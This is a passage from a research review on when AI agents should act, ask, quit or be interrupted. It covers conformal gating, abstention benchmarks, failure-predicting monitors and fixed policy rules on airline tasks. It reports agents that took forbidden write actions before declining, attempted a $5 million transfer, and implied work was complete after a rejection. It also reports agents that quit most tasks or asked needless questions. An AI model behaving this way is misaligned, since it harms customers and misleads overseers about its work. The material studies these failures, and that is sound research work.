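2. For each example, the method subtracts the probability that the model gave the right option from 1. The score is high when the model thought the right option unlikely.
3. For a target success rate of 85%, it sorts the 400 scores and takes the 341st smallest as the cut-off (401 × 0.85, rounded up).
4. In a new scenario, it keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 minus the cut-off.
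5. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

If the cut-off is 0.7, for example, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.3. The robot acts when the model gives the plastic bowl 0.90 and the metal one 0.06, and asks when the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.40.

The options that remain include the right one in at least 85% of new scenarios. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, because the cut-off is based on how the model did on the examples, and a worse model asks for help more often. In a kitchen test with an 85% target, KnowNo asked for help in 67% of scenarios with one model and 86% with GPT-3.5. For tasks with several steps, each example gets the score of its worst step, so the guarantee covers the whole plan. The strict version of the guarantee depends on which 400 examples the operator drew,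 so Ren and colleagues tightened the cut-off to make it hold for 99% of such draws.

In 50 trials of sorting toy food on a table, the robot's plans were right 76% of the time, just above the 75% target, compared with 41% without help. But it asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. Few airlines would accept an agent that asked this often. A later section covers how often agents in everyday use ask.

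The guarantee also has limits. It applies to all scenarios taken together, including those in which a person made the choice. In the kitchen, plans were right 87% of the time and the robot acted alone in about a third of scenarios. If all the wrong plans had fallen in that third, the robot would have been wrong in about four of ten cases where it acted alone, and the guarantee would still have held. All mistakes count equally, whether the robot puts the metal bowl in the microwave or an apple in the wrong bin. The guarantee also assumes that new scenarios resemble the examples, that people answer correctly and that the robot can do what it plans. In the kitchen, the robot completed only 76% of tasks because it sometimes dropped or missed things after choosing the right plan.

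A very low error rate again requires more data. For a target of 99.8%, step 3 calls for the 401st smallest of 400 scores, which does not exist, so the method keeps every option and the robot always asks. The robot would need at least 499 examples before it could act alone. Piatrashyn and colleagues add that scoring every possible action can take too much computation when there are many, as for an agent choosing among hundreds of flights.

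### Quitting

An agent that can't resolve its doubt can stop. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents would stop if told they could. They used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts, medical records and smart locks. The user means no harm but leaves out important information, and the simulation steers towards situations in which a careless agent would cause damage. In one task, a user asks the agent to give Alice Smith access for a delivery but doesn't provide enough information to identify her, so a careless agent may open the door to a stranger.

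The experiment compared three prompts. The first was a standard agent prompt. The second added permission to quit at any time. The third required the agent to quit if it could not rule out bad consequences or needed more information to act safely. A researcher who had not seen ToolEmu wrote that instruction, so its wording is less likely to have been fitted to the test. Another model, Qwen3-32B, scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

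Across 12 models (one counted twice, with and without extended reasoning), the permission to quit raised average safety by 0.17 and lowered average helpfulness by 0.007. The instruction to quit raised average safety by 0.40 and lowered average helpfulness by 0.03.

| Model | Safety, standard prompt | Safety, told when to quit | Helpfulness, standard prompt | Helpfulness, told when to quit | Tasks quit |
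|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0% |

The average loss of helpfulness was small, but the change differed between closed and open models. Among the six closed models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10. Among the open models, most of which rarely quit, safety rose by about 0.15 and helpfulness rose slightly. Claude 4 Sonnet lost almost no helpfulness by abandoning 72% of its tasks, because it had been scoring only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness. Quitting that often on ordinary requests would make an agent much less helpful. ToolEmu has no matching set of safe tasks, so the experiment can't measure how often the same instruction would make an agent abandon work it should have done.

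Training a model to abstain can also lower its accuracy. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models fine-tuned to decline questions they could not answer. Accuracy fell from 49.1% to 22.7% for one small model and from 57.9% to 24.5% for a larger one. Part of the drop occurred because these two models had learned to decline whenever the supplied documents lacked the answer, while the test also accepted answers from memory. A third model, trained without documents, lost about four percentage points.

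An agent can also reconsider at every step whether to continue. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove that a model that stops whenever the expected value of continuing falls below the value of a fallback, such as a person or a stronger model, does at least as well as one that never stops. The proof assumes that the model knows both values exactly. In practice, they trained a small probe on the model's activations to estimate the chance that an unfinished solution would end in a correct answer. On olympiad mathematics, Qwen2.5 solved 43% of problems. When it abandoned the least promising 90% of its attempts, 91% of the answers it finished were correct, compared with 75% for the best competing method.

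An agent that stops halfway through a rebooking leaves the customer with a cancelled flight and no new one, whereas an unfinished mathematical solution does no harm. The value of stopping therefore depends on which step the agent has reached, and the safest time to stop is before the first write action.

### Learning the gate from outcomes

*From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to use uncertainty as a control, describes a threshold on one signal as simple but brittle. Using such a threshold also means assuming that the agent needs help most where it is least sure. A gate can instead be trained on examples to predict where help makes a difference.

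Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, collected such examples by brute force. They took 1,864 runs by two open models on three benchmarks, went back to every step but the last, inserted one of four kinds of correction and let the agent finish. Among the corrections were a critic's comments and an action chosen by a stronger model. About 82,000 continuations later, they had a record of how much each correction at each step had changed the final score. (Corrections can also ruin a run that was going well, the subject of the next section.)

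Their gate, VoS, is a statistical model that uses 14 uncertainty measures and the step number to predict how much a correction would change the final score. It intervenes when the prediction passes a threshold. Li and colleagues set that threshold by limiting the share of successful runs that the gate may disturb. They chose the limit between 5% and 30% that gave the best scores on the training runs. This directly caps false stops, though the share can differ somewhat on new runs.

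VoS outperformed the unaided agent in all 12 combinations of benchmark, model and mode, by 7.8 points on average. In 11 of the 12, it also beat the best of five earlier triggers. One of those triggers, ReDAct's, changed the success rate by between −1.2 and +0.5 points on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated phone apps. The comparison allowed each method one intervention per run, whereas the original ReDAct made about five.

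The average combines two modes. With rollback, the gate checks the finished run and restarts the agent from an earlier step, which gave a gain of 8.7 points. Without rollback, the gate intervenes while the agent works, and the gain was 6.9 points. Only the 6.9-point figure is relevant to an agent whose actions can't be undone. Gains ranged from about 1 point for Qwen on AppWorld to 26 for the same model on ALFWorld with rollback.

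The gate's training target mattered as much as the signals it received. When Li and colleagues trained the gate to predict whether a run would fail, using it with rollback raised the Gemma model's success rate on AppWorld only from 69.0% to 69.3%. When they trained it on the measured effect of corrections, the success rate reached 73.4%. Stated confidence was of little use here too, since Gemma reported complete certainty at 86% of its steps.

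An operator would have trouble reproducing this method, because the training data requires rerunning the agent from every step, separately for each kind of task, model and correction, and the uncertainty measures require token probabilities. An airline with a good copy of its booking system could do it for its most common requests.

### Whether agents know when not to act

Without an added gate, whether an agent holds back depends on the model itself. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how readily models do so, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail. The agent should act in the first task, but in the second the detail makes acting wrong, and the agent should refuse or ask. An agent earns credit for a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that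 decides at random has an expected score of at most 25%.

A language model wrote the tasks and environments. Three people checked 100 pairs and rated 94%, 96% and 98% of them as well designed, so flaws in the benchmark may account for a few percent of the failures. For tasks that involve a write action, the scoring combines a record of whether the agent took that action with another model's judgement of the agent's final message.

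The pairs cover eight reasons not to act. The airline examples below are illustrations, and the last column is the average paired score of the 17 models.

| Reason not to act | Example at the airline | When it shows | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing parameter | "Move my flight", with no new date | Before acting | 51% |
| Ambiguous action | "Sort out Friday", which could mean change or cancel | Before acting | 39% |
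| Conflicting constraints | Arrive by noon on a flight that leaves at one | Before acting | 33% |
| High stakes | Cancel forty non-refundable tickets on a one-line request | Before acting | 36% |
| Insufficient tools | A refund, when the agent has no refund tool | Before acting | 67% |
| Tool failure | The fare lookup returns an error | During the run | 56% |
| Conflicting evidence | Two records give different travel dates | During the run | 28% |
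| Emergent risk | A lookup reveals that the change would cancel the return flight | During the run | 55% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest paired accuracy, 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. The average was 45.7%, and GPT-4o had the lowest score, 33.0%. The models chose correctly on 80.6% of the tasks where they should have acted and 59.1% of those where they should not. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.5% and 65.4% on these two kinds of task, while Opus 4.7 scored 76.5% and 79.0%, making it the only model that was better at holding back than at acting. Each model attempted each task once, so the results do not show how often it would make the same choice again.

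Being good at tasks did not make a model good at declining them. Within a model, success on one half of a pair was almost unrelated to success on the other. Newer Claude and Gemini models had improved mainly by abstaining more accurately, whereas newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models had become better at acting and worse at abstaining. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) found something similar with questions that nobody could know the answer to. How often agents committed to an answer ranged from never to always, depending on the model, with no clear relation to ability. The latest models with published AgentAbstain scores are Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Scores for newer models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude-5-Sonnet, are hard to guess because the model families had been changing in such different ways.

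The threshold formula implies that agents should be more careful when a mistake would change something in the world. These agents were not, since they abstained correctly on 58.5% of tasks that involved write actions and 61.8% of tasks that asked only for information. An operator can't rely on the model to raise its own threshold before an irreversible step, so the scaffold has to raise it.

In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have abstained (115 runs), it took the action and only then said it was declining. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acted before declining in roughly one in ten of the relevant tasks with write actions. In 17.8% of runs, the agent held back but never said so, which does no damage but leaves the customer thinking that the job is done or still under way. In three cases,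 a model tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

More information would not have prevented many of these failures. Where the reason to stop came up during the run, 74% of the agents that failed had already received it in a tool's result and carried on. *Agentic Abstention*, by Luo, Wen and Wang, distinguishes between agents that stop as soon as a task proves impossible, agents that stop only after further pointless tool calls, and agents that never stop. If the extra calls are searches, stopping late only wastes computation, but if one of them cancels a flight, stopping late has the same result as never stopping.

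### Asking without need

Agents can also ask unnecessary questions. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, point out that missing information does not always matter. If a customer hasn't said whether she prefers the window or the aisle and the only free seat is by the window, her answer can't change the booking. An agent should act if one action is acceptable under every possible answer. It should ask if each answer leads to an acceptable action but no single action suits them all. If no action would satisfy the request whatever the answer, the agent should propose the smallest permitted change to the constraints.

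The benchmark applies this rule to choosing apartments, scheduling meetings, allocating objects and matching people with each other. A program computes the correct decision, so no language model has to judge it. Each task is paired with another that involves the same kind of uncertainty but calls for the opposite decision about whether to step in.

GPT-6-Astra made the right decision on 92.6% of 4,320 tasks, and on both tasks in 85.6% of the pairs. Of its 321 errors, 303 came on tasks where it should simply have acted. It got 14% of those tasks wrong, compared with under 1% of the tasks that called for a question or a change. Claude-5-Sonnet's error rates were about 22% and 4%. On AgentAbstain, by contrast, most models were too ready to act. The models here are newer, but the tasks are also very different (single-turn puzzles without tools), so the results don't show that newer models have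 become more hesitant as agents.

Many of these errors come from how the prompt is worded. In a separate set of 540 pairs, the two halves of each pair matched in features that might have given the answer away. GPT-6-Astra got both halves right in 76.7% of these pairs, and in 98.3% when the prompt spelled out exactly what an action, a question or a proposed change had to contain. Claude-5-Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro also improved with the more explicit prompt.

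## When interrupting an agent helps and when it harms

Interrupting an agent needlessly can make it fail the whole task, whereas a needless question only takes a moment of the customer's time. Suppose the airline agent has found the right Saturday flight, and a monitor warns it that the change will probably fail. The agent may drop that flight, search again and book a worse one. How often warnings lead the agent to abandon a correct choice matters as much as how well the monitor predicts failure.

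### The disruption and recovery formula

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, ran agents on the same tasks with and without a monitor. A recovery is a task that the agent fails alone and completes when interrupted. A disruption is a task that it completes alone and fails when interrupted. Let p be the agent's failure rate without the monitor, r the share of those failures that become successes, and d the share of successes that become failures. Then

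change in success rate = pr − (1 − p)d.

The change is positive when pr is greater than d − pd. Moving pd to the other side gives p(r + d) > d, so interrupting helps only when

p > d/(r + d).

The monitor's accuracy matters only through its effect on d and r. A more accurate monitor can lower d by interrupting fewer good runs and raise r by catching more bad ones, but both rates also depend on what the agent does after an interruption.

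In a pilot on 50 of ALFWorld's household tasks, the model Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time. Interruptions had a recovery rate of about 12% and a disruption rate of about 56%, so they should help only when the agent's failure rate is above 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. At a failure rate of 89%, interrupting should raise the success rate by 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points. An agent that fails only 10% of the time but reacts to interruptions in the same way would lose 0.90 × 0.56 − 0.10 × 0.12, or about 49 points.

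The 49 points are an illustration, because r and d may not carry over to another agent. The household agent succeeded so rarely that the estimate of d comes from about five successes per pass through the tasks. Some of those may have been lucky, and the agent might have failed the same tasks on a second try without interruption. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026), a study of robot control, three identical runs without intervention disagreed on 39% to 60% of starting points. The study therefore measures recovery and disruption between identical runs and subtracts those rates from the ones measured with intervention. On average, chance changes cancel out in the net gain on the tasks tested, but they don't when someone applies the two rates to an agent with a different failure rate.

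HotpotQA gives a less extreme estimate. In one pass through 100 questions, interruptions made 11 of Qwen-3-8B's 58 correct answers wrong and corrected 7 of its 42 wrong ones. These counts put d at 19% and r at 17%, so the threshold is 53%. At those rates, interrupting an agent that fails 10% of the time would lower its accuracy by about 15 percentage points.

### An accurate critic and worse results

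As the monitor in these experiments, Vasudev and colleagues trained a small language model, the critic, to predict at each step whether the run would fail. Its AUROC on held-out tasks was 0.94. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the scaffold either undid the agent's last action and let it try again (rollback), or kept the action and added a warning. The scaffold could intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions. They tested each method with the critic's raw probabilities and with calibrated ones, for four versions in total.

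| Benchmark | Agent | Success without critic | Best of four versions | Worst of four versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| HotpotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| HotpotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
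| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

No version raised success on HotpotQA or GAIA. MiniMax-M2.1 lost about 26 points on HotpotQA even with the mildest version, and at least 30 on GAIA. The clearest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen-3-8B with warnings on the household tasks. The pilot results correctly implied a gain there but overestimated it, since the pilot's rates imply 8 points at Qwen's 94% failure rate on the full set of 202 tasks. Rollback gained between 1 and 2 points.

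Better timing would not have stopped the critic from lowering accuracy on HotpotQA. Qwen-3-8B answered 57% of the questions correctly alone, and fewer with the critic at each of the six thresholds tried, from 0.4 to 0.9. It got 51% at the standard threshold and 49% when the scaffold interrupted just as often but at random steps.

All the disruptions on HotpotQA occurred in runs where the agent would have answered correctly within its first two steps. One agent, asked when a variety show began, had the right year, 1974, at once, but after three interruptions it searched at length and answered 2004. With interruptions, the share of MiniMax-M2.1's runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. Preventing early interruptions avoids some of this harm, but it also removed the benefit on the household tasks. When the critic could act only late in the run, Qwen-3-8B succeeded on 4.3%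 of these tasks with rollback and 5.8% with warnings, no better than without a critic.

More detailed feedback had mixed effects. Replacing the standard warning with an explanation written for the specific case raised Qwen's HotpotQA score from 49.7% to 54.0%, which was still below its score when working alone. The same change lowered MiniMax's score from 36.7% to 24.7%.

Even perfect prediction of failures would have gained little with these methods. If the scaffold interrupted only runs that were going to fail, d would be zero and the gain would be pr. Vasudev and colleagues estimate this maximum gain at 4.0 to 7.7 points for the three agents on HotpotQA. If a task can safely be run twice, always picking the better of two finished runs would gain 6.7 to 11 points.

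They recommend a pilot before deploying a monitor. The operator runs 50 to 100 tasks with and without the monitor, estimates p, r and d, and deploys it only if p exceeds the threshold by a safe margin. A pilot of this size would reveal a collapse like MiniMax's, but it is too small to measure a modest effect on a good agent. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time fails only about five times in 50 tasks, which is too few to estimate r well. The operator would also have to repeat the pilot for each agent and each kind of task.

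### Hard tasks and bad runs

A critic with an AUROC of 0.94 should beat random timing by more than two points. One likely reason it didn't is that a critic can reach that score by identifying hard tasks, even if it can't detect when a run is going wrong.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two software repairs that one agent attempted ten times each. The agent succeeded in nine attempts at the first repair and one attempt at the second. A predictor could ignore what happens in each run and assign a 10% risk of failure to every attempt at the first repair and a 90% risk to every attempt at the second. Its AUROC would be 0.90 over all 20 runs, but only 0.5 within the ten attempts at either repair, because those attempts all have the same score.

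The usual, pooled AUROC compares every failed run with every successful one. If w is the share of those pairs in which both runs come from the same agent on the same task, then

pooled AUROC = w × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) × (AUROC across the other pairs).

In the collections of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, w was below 0.1%, so a predictor's ability to tell good runs from bad ones on the same task hardly affected its pooled score. On 80,036 runs of a coding agent, a score based only on how often the agent failed each task reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945. Task difficulty alone could also give a pooled AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98 on the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench.

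Monitors that read the first few steps of a run, including published systems and probes on the model's activations, mostly scored 0.50 to 0.55 within tasks. In one large collection, the score rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. Scores were also higher for weaker agents. Across 17 models, the within-task score was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest, so failures may become harder to predict as agents improve.

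Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, found a similar result with seven more recent models on 500 software issues. Scoring each issue by how many of 16 other models had failed it gave an AUROC of 0.92. Predictors based on the agent's steps reached about 0.62 and added nothing measurable once the issue's difficulty and the model's general ability were known. These predictors were fairly simple and did not use the issue's text, and each model attempted each issue only once.

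Even so, bad runs are common. In a separate set of repeated attempts by two older Llama models, 42% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between runs of the same model on the same issue. A retry could fix many of those failures if an alarm identified them. Shi and Assunção show why an alarm based on difficulty flags the wrong failures. Suppose half the issues are easy, with a 90% chance of success on each try, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Nine in ten failures then occur on hard issues, where a retry works only 10% of the time. This alarm flags those and misses the failures on easy issues, which a retry would fix 90% of the time.

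The critic's 0.94 is also a pooled score, from only 21 test tasks, so differences in task difficulty may account for much of it. Knowing that a task is hard can help an operator decide before the run whether to use a stronger model or ask a person, but it doesn't help them choose which attempts at that task to interrupt. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget, ranking tasks by expected difficulty and token use solved up to 3.5 times as many as taking them in order. Adding a monitor that aborted runs early did not improve results further. They estimated that, on one set of coding tasks, aborting would start to help only once the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

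### Predicting the effect of an interruption

A monitor could estimate a run's risk of failure perfectly and still trigger the wrong response. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed runs of household tasks to a chosen point and tried each of three options from there: carrying on, handing over to an expert program, and quitting. Where the predicted chance of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%. When quitting was best, handing over would have helped too little to justify it. Recalibration can't separate these two groups because it keeps the scores in the same order.

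They then trained a controller on the measured results of each option. On 300 new tasks, it handed over 35% of runs to GPT-5.4, and 45% of runs succeeded. A controller triggered by predicted failure handed over 48% of runs and had a success rate of 37%. VoS, the trained gate in the previous section, showed the same pattern. The advantage was small on two reasoning benchmarks, where the only available intervention was asking the same model to check its answer.

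In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of replay to test a milder intervention. They gave a household agent outdated observations or withheld observations, and trained a rule to decide when the agent should look at its surroundings again. Success rose from 70.3% to 73.3% over 300 runs, a net gain of nine successful runs, and the rule did not trigger in any of the 75 runs with correct observations. However, the researchers had introduced the errors themselves, and looking again was well suited to correcting them.

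Duan, Jia and Chen (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, found that agents can recover from some errors unaided, and that this can help them with later errors of the same type. They recommend intervening mainly where self-recovery is unlikely. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026) compared automatic triggers with the points people had marked for intervention in debugging runs, and concluded that these markings are too unreliable to serve as a target.

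The response to an alarm also matters. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of robot monitors, found that replacing an immediate stop and reset with a scripted recovery move cut the excess cost of the same alarms by a factor of 3 to 13. Yet in the two main tests with strong control policies, no monitor was shown to have a lower cost than never intervening.

### Early abort, restart and repair

Several experiments report clear benefits from stopping or correcting a run. They differ from the critic experiments in what counts as a benefit, what the agent receives after the interruption, or how exact the alarm is.

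*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much computation is saved by aborting runs early. Probes on a small model's activations score each of the first six rounds of a run, and the scaffold aborts the run if a score is too high. The operator chooses what share of the runs that would succeed must survive all six checks. Checks that each pass 98% of these runs don't guarantee 98% overall, because they may reject different runs, so the method sets all six thresholds together. At a target of 90%, it saved 25% to 60% of generated tokens, depending on the model and the task. Aborted runs are not retried, so r is zero and the success rate can only fall. The probes may be detecting hard tasks, but this matters less when the aim is to save tokens, since attempting a hopeless task wastes them too. Certifying with 95% confidence that 99% of successful runs survive takes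 at least 299 successful test runs, none aborted.

In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) abort a coding agent's run and restart the task. Their monitor watches the agent from step 20 onwards, and when it raises an alarm, the same model starts again without the old conversation. In one version, the model also receives the old run's code edits as a patch, which is not applied at first and which it can inspect, apply or ignore.

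With Qwen3.6-27B, restarting with the old edits raised success on SWE-bench Verified from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting from nothing raised it only to 66.8%. Based on the reported rates, in every 1,000 runs the monitor stopped about 228 that would have failed and 160 that would have succeeded. Restarting from nothing rescued 46 of the runs that would have failed and lost 44 of those that would have succeeded. Restarting with the edits rescued 66 and lost 14. In the formula, the edits cut d from 6.6% to 2.1% and raised r from 14% to 20%, which lowered the threshold from 32% to 10%. The agent's failure rate was 33%, just above the threshold for restarting from nothing, so that method barely broke even. Restarting with the edits used 44% more tokens than a single run, and restarting from nothing used 18% more.

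Wang and colleagues also found that written advice from a stronger model, given while the agent worked, raised a weaker agent's success by 4.2 points but lowered that of Qwen3.6-27B by 3.2. Advice can help strong agents too. In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026), monitoring and corrective advice raised MiniMax-M2.5's scores by about 5 points on each of two coding benchmarks. An earlier MiniMax model had collapsed under the critic, but the tasks were different, and the critic's standard warning was only that the agent might fail, with no suggestion of what to do instead. Where more frequent interventions gave worse results, the researchers traced the problem to misleading advice.

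These coding results depend on being able to undo the agent's work. A restart can reset a coding agent's private copy of the code, but it cannot reverse a flight change. In airline tasks, the alarm would have to come before the first write action, which may be early in the run, when monitors have the least information. *AgentTether* (2026) tested interventions during second attempts at customer-service tasks that an agent had already failed. The interventions repaired a net ten more tasks in banking and one more in retail, but made no difference in airline tasks. Because the test included only failed tasks, it could not show how often the same interventions would ruin a first attempt that would otherwise have succeeded.

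The alarm can also be more exact. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) used short programs that use the tool results to recompute the total an agent reports, and check that the agent made every required call. In the main comparison, these programs caught 96% of failures and flagged none of 63 correct runs. A statistical monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 17% of the correct runs.

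After an alarm, the scaffold returned the agent to the last step at which it had gathered facts and reported which check had failed. This repaired 45% of the wrong runs, compared with 16% when the agent just retried from the same step. Adding the computed values to the report did no better, at 36%. Over 120 runs, success rose from 52% to 73%, with 25 recoveries and no disruptions. When d is zero, the threshold is also zero, so interrupting raises the success rate at any failure rate as long as some runs recover. The tasks were small and used mock tools, and the method works only when a program can verify a fact exactly, such as a sum or a missing call.

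## Policy checks written as fixed rules

An airline's policy contains many conditions that a program can verify exactly, such as whether a customer made a booking in the last 24 hours. A fixed rule is an ordinary function that tests such a condition before a tool call runs. It takes the tool's name, the call's arguments and the current state of the database, and returns "allow" or "reject" with a reason. The function uses no language model and changes nothing, so it always gives the same answer for the same call and data.

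### A forbidden cancellation, with and without a rule

In τ²-bench's airline tasks, the agent works under a written policy that limits when it may cancel a reservation. If the customer has already flown part of the trip, the agent must pass the case to a person. Otherwise it may cancel if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason for cancelling. In pseudocode, the rule could look like this:

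```
check(tool, arguments, database):
    if tool is not cancel_reservation:      allow
    r = database.reservation(arguments.reservation_id)

    if r has a flown segment:               reject "Trip already begun.

Transfer to a person."
    if now - r.booking_time <= 24 hours:    allow
    if r has an airline-cancelled segment:  allow
    if r.cabin is business:                 allow
    if r.insurance is yes:                  allow
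    reject "Not booked within 24 hours, not cancelled by the
            airline, not business class, not insured."
```

The insurance line is more generous than the policy, because the database does not record why the customer wants to cancel.

Suppose a customer with an uninsured economy ticket, bought five days ago, asks to cancel because a meeting has moved. The agent asks for confirmation, the customer says yes, and the agent calls the cancellation tool. Without the rule, the tool cancels the reservation and returns a success message, so the database is wrong and no error is reported. With the rule, the scaffold first checks whether any of the four grounds for cancellation applies. None does, so it leaves the database unchanged and returns a rejection to the agent instead of the tool's result.

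*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) describes a case like this on τ²-bench. A simulated customer asked to cancel an ineligible reservation and confirmed when prompted, and the agent tried to cancel it. After that attempt was rejected, the agent told the customer why none of the four grounds for cancellation applied, and the run passed.

The agent needs to learn immediately that its action was rejected. In a separate experiment on simulated project work, Zhang and colleagues at first told the agent about a rejection only on its next turn. A smaller model replied as if the work was complete after 70 of 86 rejections. When the notice came in the same turn, it did so after none of 89.

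### When the check itself crashes

A rule can crash, for example when a reservation has no booking time. The scaffold must then either let the call through (failing open) or block it (failing closed). Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, chose to fail open and log the error, so that bugs in their rules would not cause false stops. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, chose to fail closed, putting safety ahead of availability.

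The formula used earlier for thresholds can help with this choice. Suppose 4% of proposed changes are wrong, a right change is worth 1, and asking a person loses 0.2. Letting an unchecked call through loses 0.04 × (1 + L) on average, where L is the harm of a wrong change. At L = 1 this is 0.08, so failing open loses less than asking. At L = 99 it is 4, or twenty times the loss from asking. An airline could therefore fail open for seat changes and closed for cancellations that it can't reverse. Records that crash a rule may also be unusual, and the agent may make more mistakes on them, which is a reason to block more often than this estimate suggests.

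A missing fact can cause the same problem without a crash. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) distinguish prohibitions from preconditions. A prohibition, such as "do not cancel if the customer has flown", allows the call when the flight record is missing. A precondition, such as "cancel only if the customer has confirmed", blocks the call when the record contains no confirmation. They prefer preconditions for confirmation and authorization.

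### Results on the airline tasks

Reddy and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini, an older small model, five times on each of τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks. In 78% of the failures, the final database was wrong even though no tool had returned an error. That figure includes any wrong final state, such as a permitted change to the wrong flight, so fixed rules could not have prevented all of them.

The main test used four rules, which covered cancellation eligibility, baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and write actions on records the agent had not yet read. With these rules, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). In a replication with 15 new runs per task, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%, a gain of 12.3 points. The chance that all five runs of a task succeed (pass^5) rose from 8% to 26%.

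Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks where a rule blocked at least one call. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. With the same rules, GPT-5.2's success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but this test had only five runs per task and no replication, and the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. GPT-5.2's success rose from 33.3% to 66.7% on the 18 tasks where a rule blocked a call and fell slightly on the rest.

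Reddy and colleagues then checked every blocked call against the benchmark's reference solution. They counted a block as correct if the reference solution did not include the call. The audit included a fifth rule, on basic-economy tickets, that was not in the main test.

| Rule | Calls blocked | Correct blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Read before writing | 90 | 70 | 78% |
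| Baggage charges | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Basic-economy tickets | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% |

Of the five rules, only the cancellation rule lowered success when it was removed. The baggage rule fired 42 times, and 40 of those were false stops. The main test included this rule, so a corrected set might have done better. A fixed rule can be consistently wrong, and only an audit like this one would reveal the error.

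The cancellation rule was particularly effective in a task where the customer lies about the booking time to get a cancellation. Across several setups with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, the agent handled this task correctly in 16 of 16 runs with the rules and in at most 1 of 16 without them. The rule uses the booking time in the database, so the customer's claim doesn't affect it.

The study has some weaknesses. Reddy and colleagues wrote the rules from the policy and tested them on the same 50 tasks, and the replication reran those tasks. Reddy and colleagues did not test whether a firmer instruction in the prompt would have worked as well, and part of the gain may come from the information in the rejection message. The size of the gain also depends on the mix of tasks, since it was 30 points on eight tasks selected for frequent violations.

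Other groups have tested their own rules on the same benchmark. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) ran three models from leading companies four times on each task. The user simulators and other settings differ between studies, so the table is useful mainly for comparing each model with and without rules.

| Study | Model | Success without rules | Success with rules |
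|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Reddy and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 81.0% |
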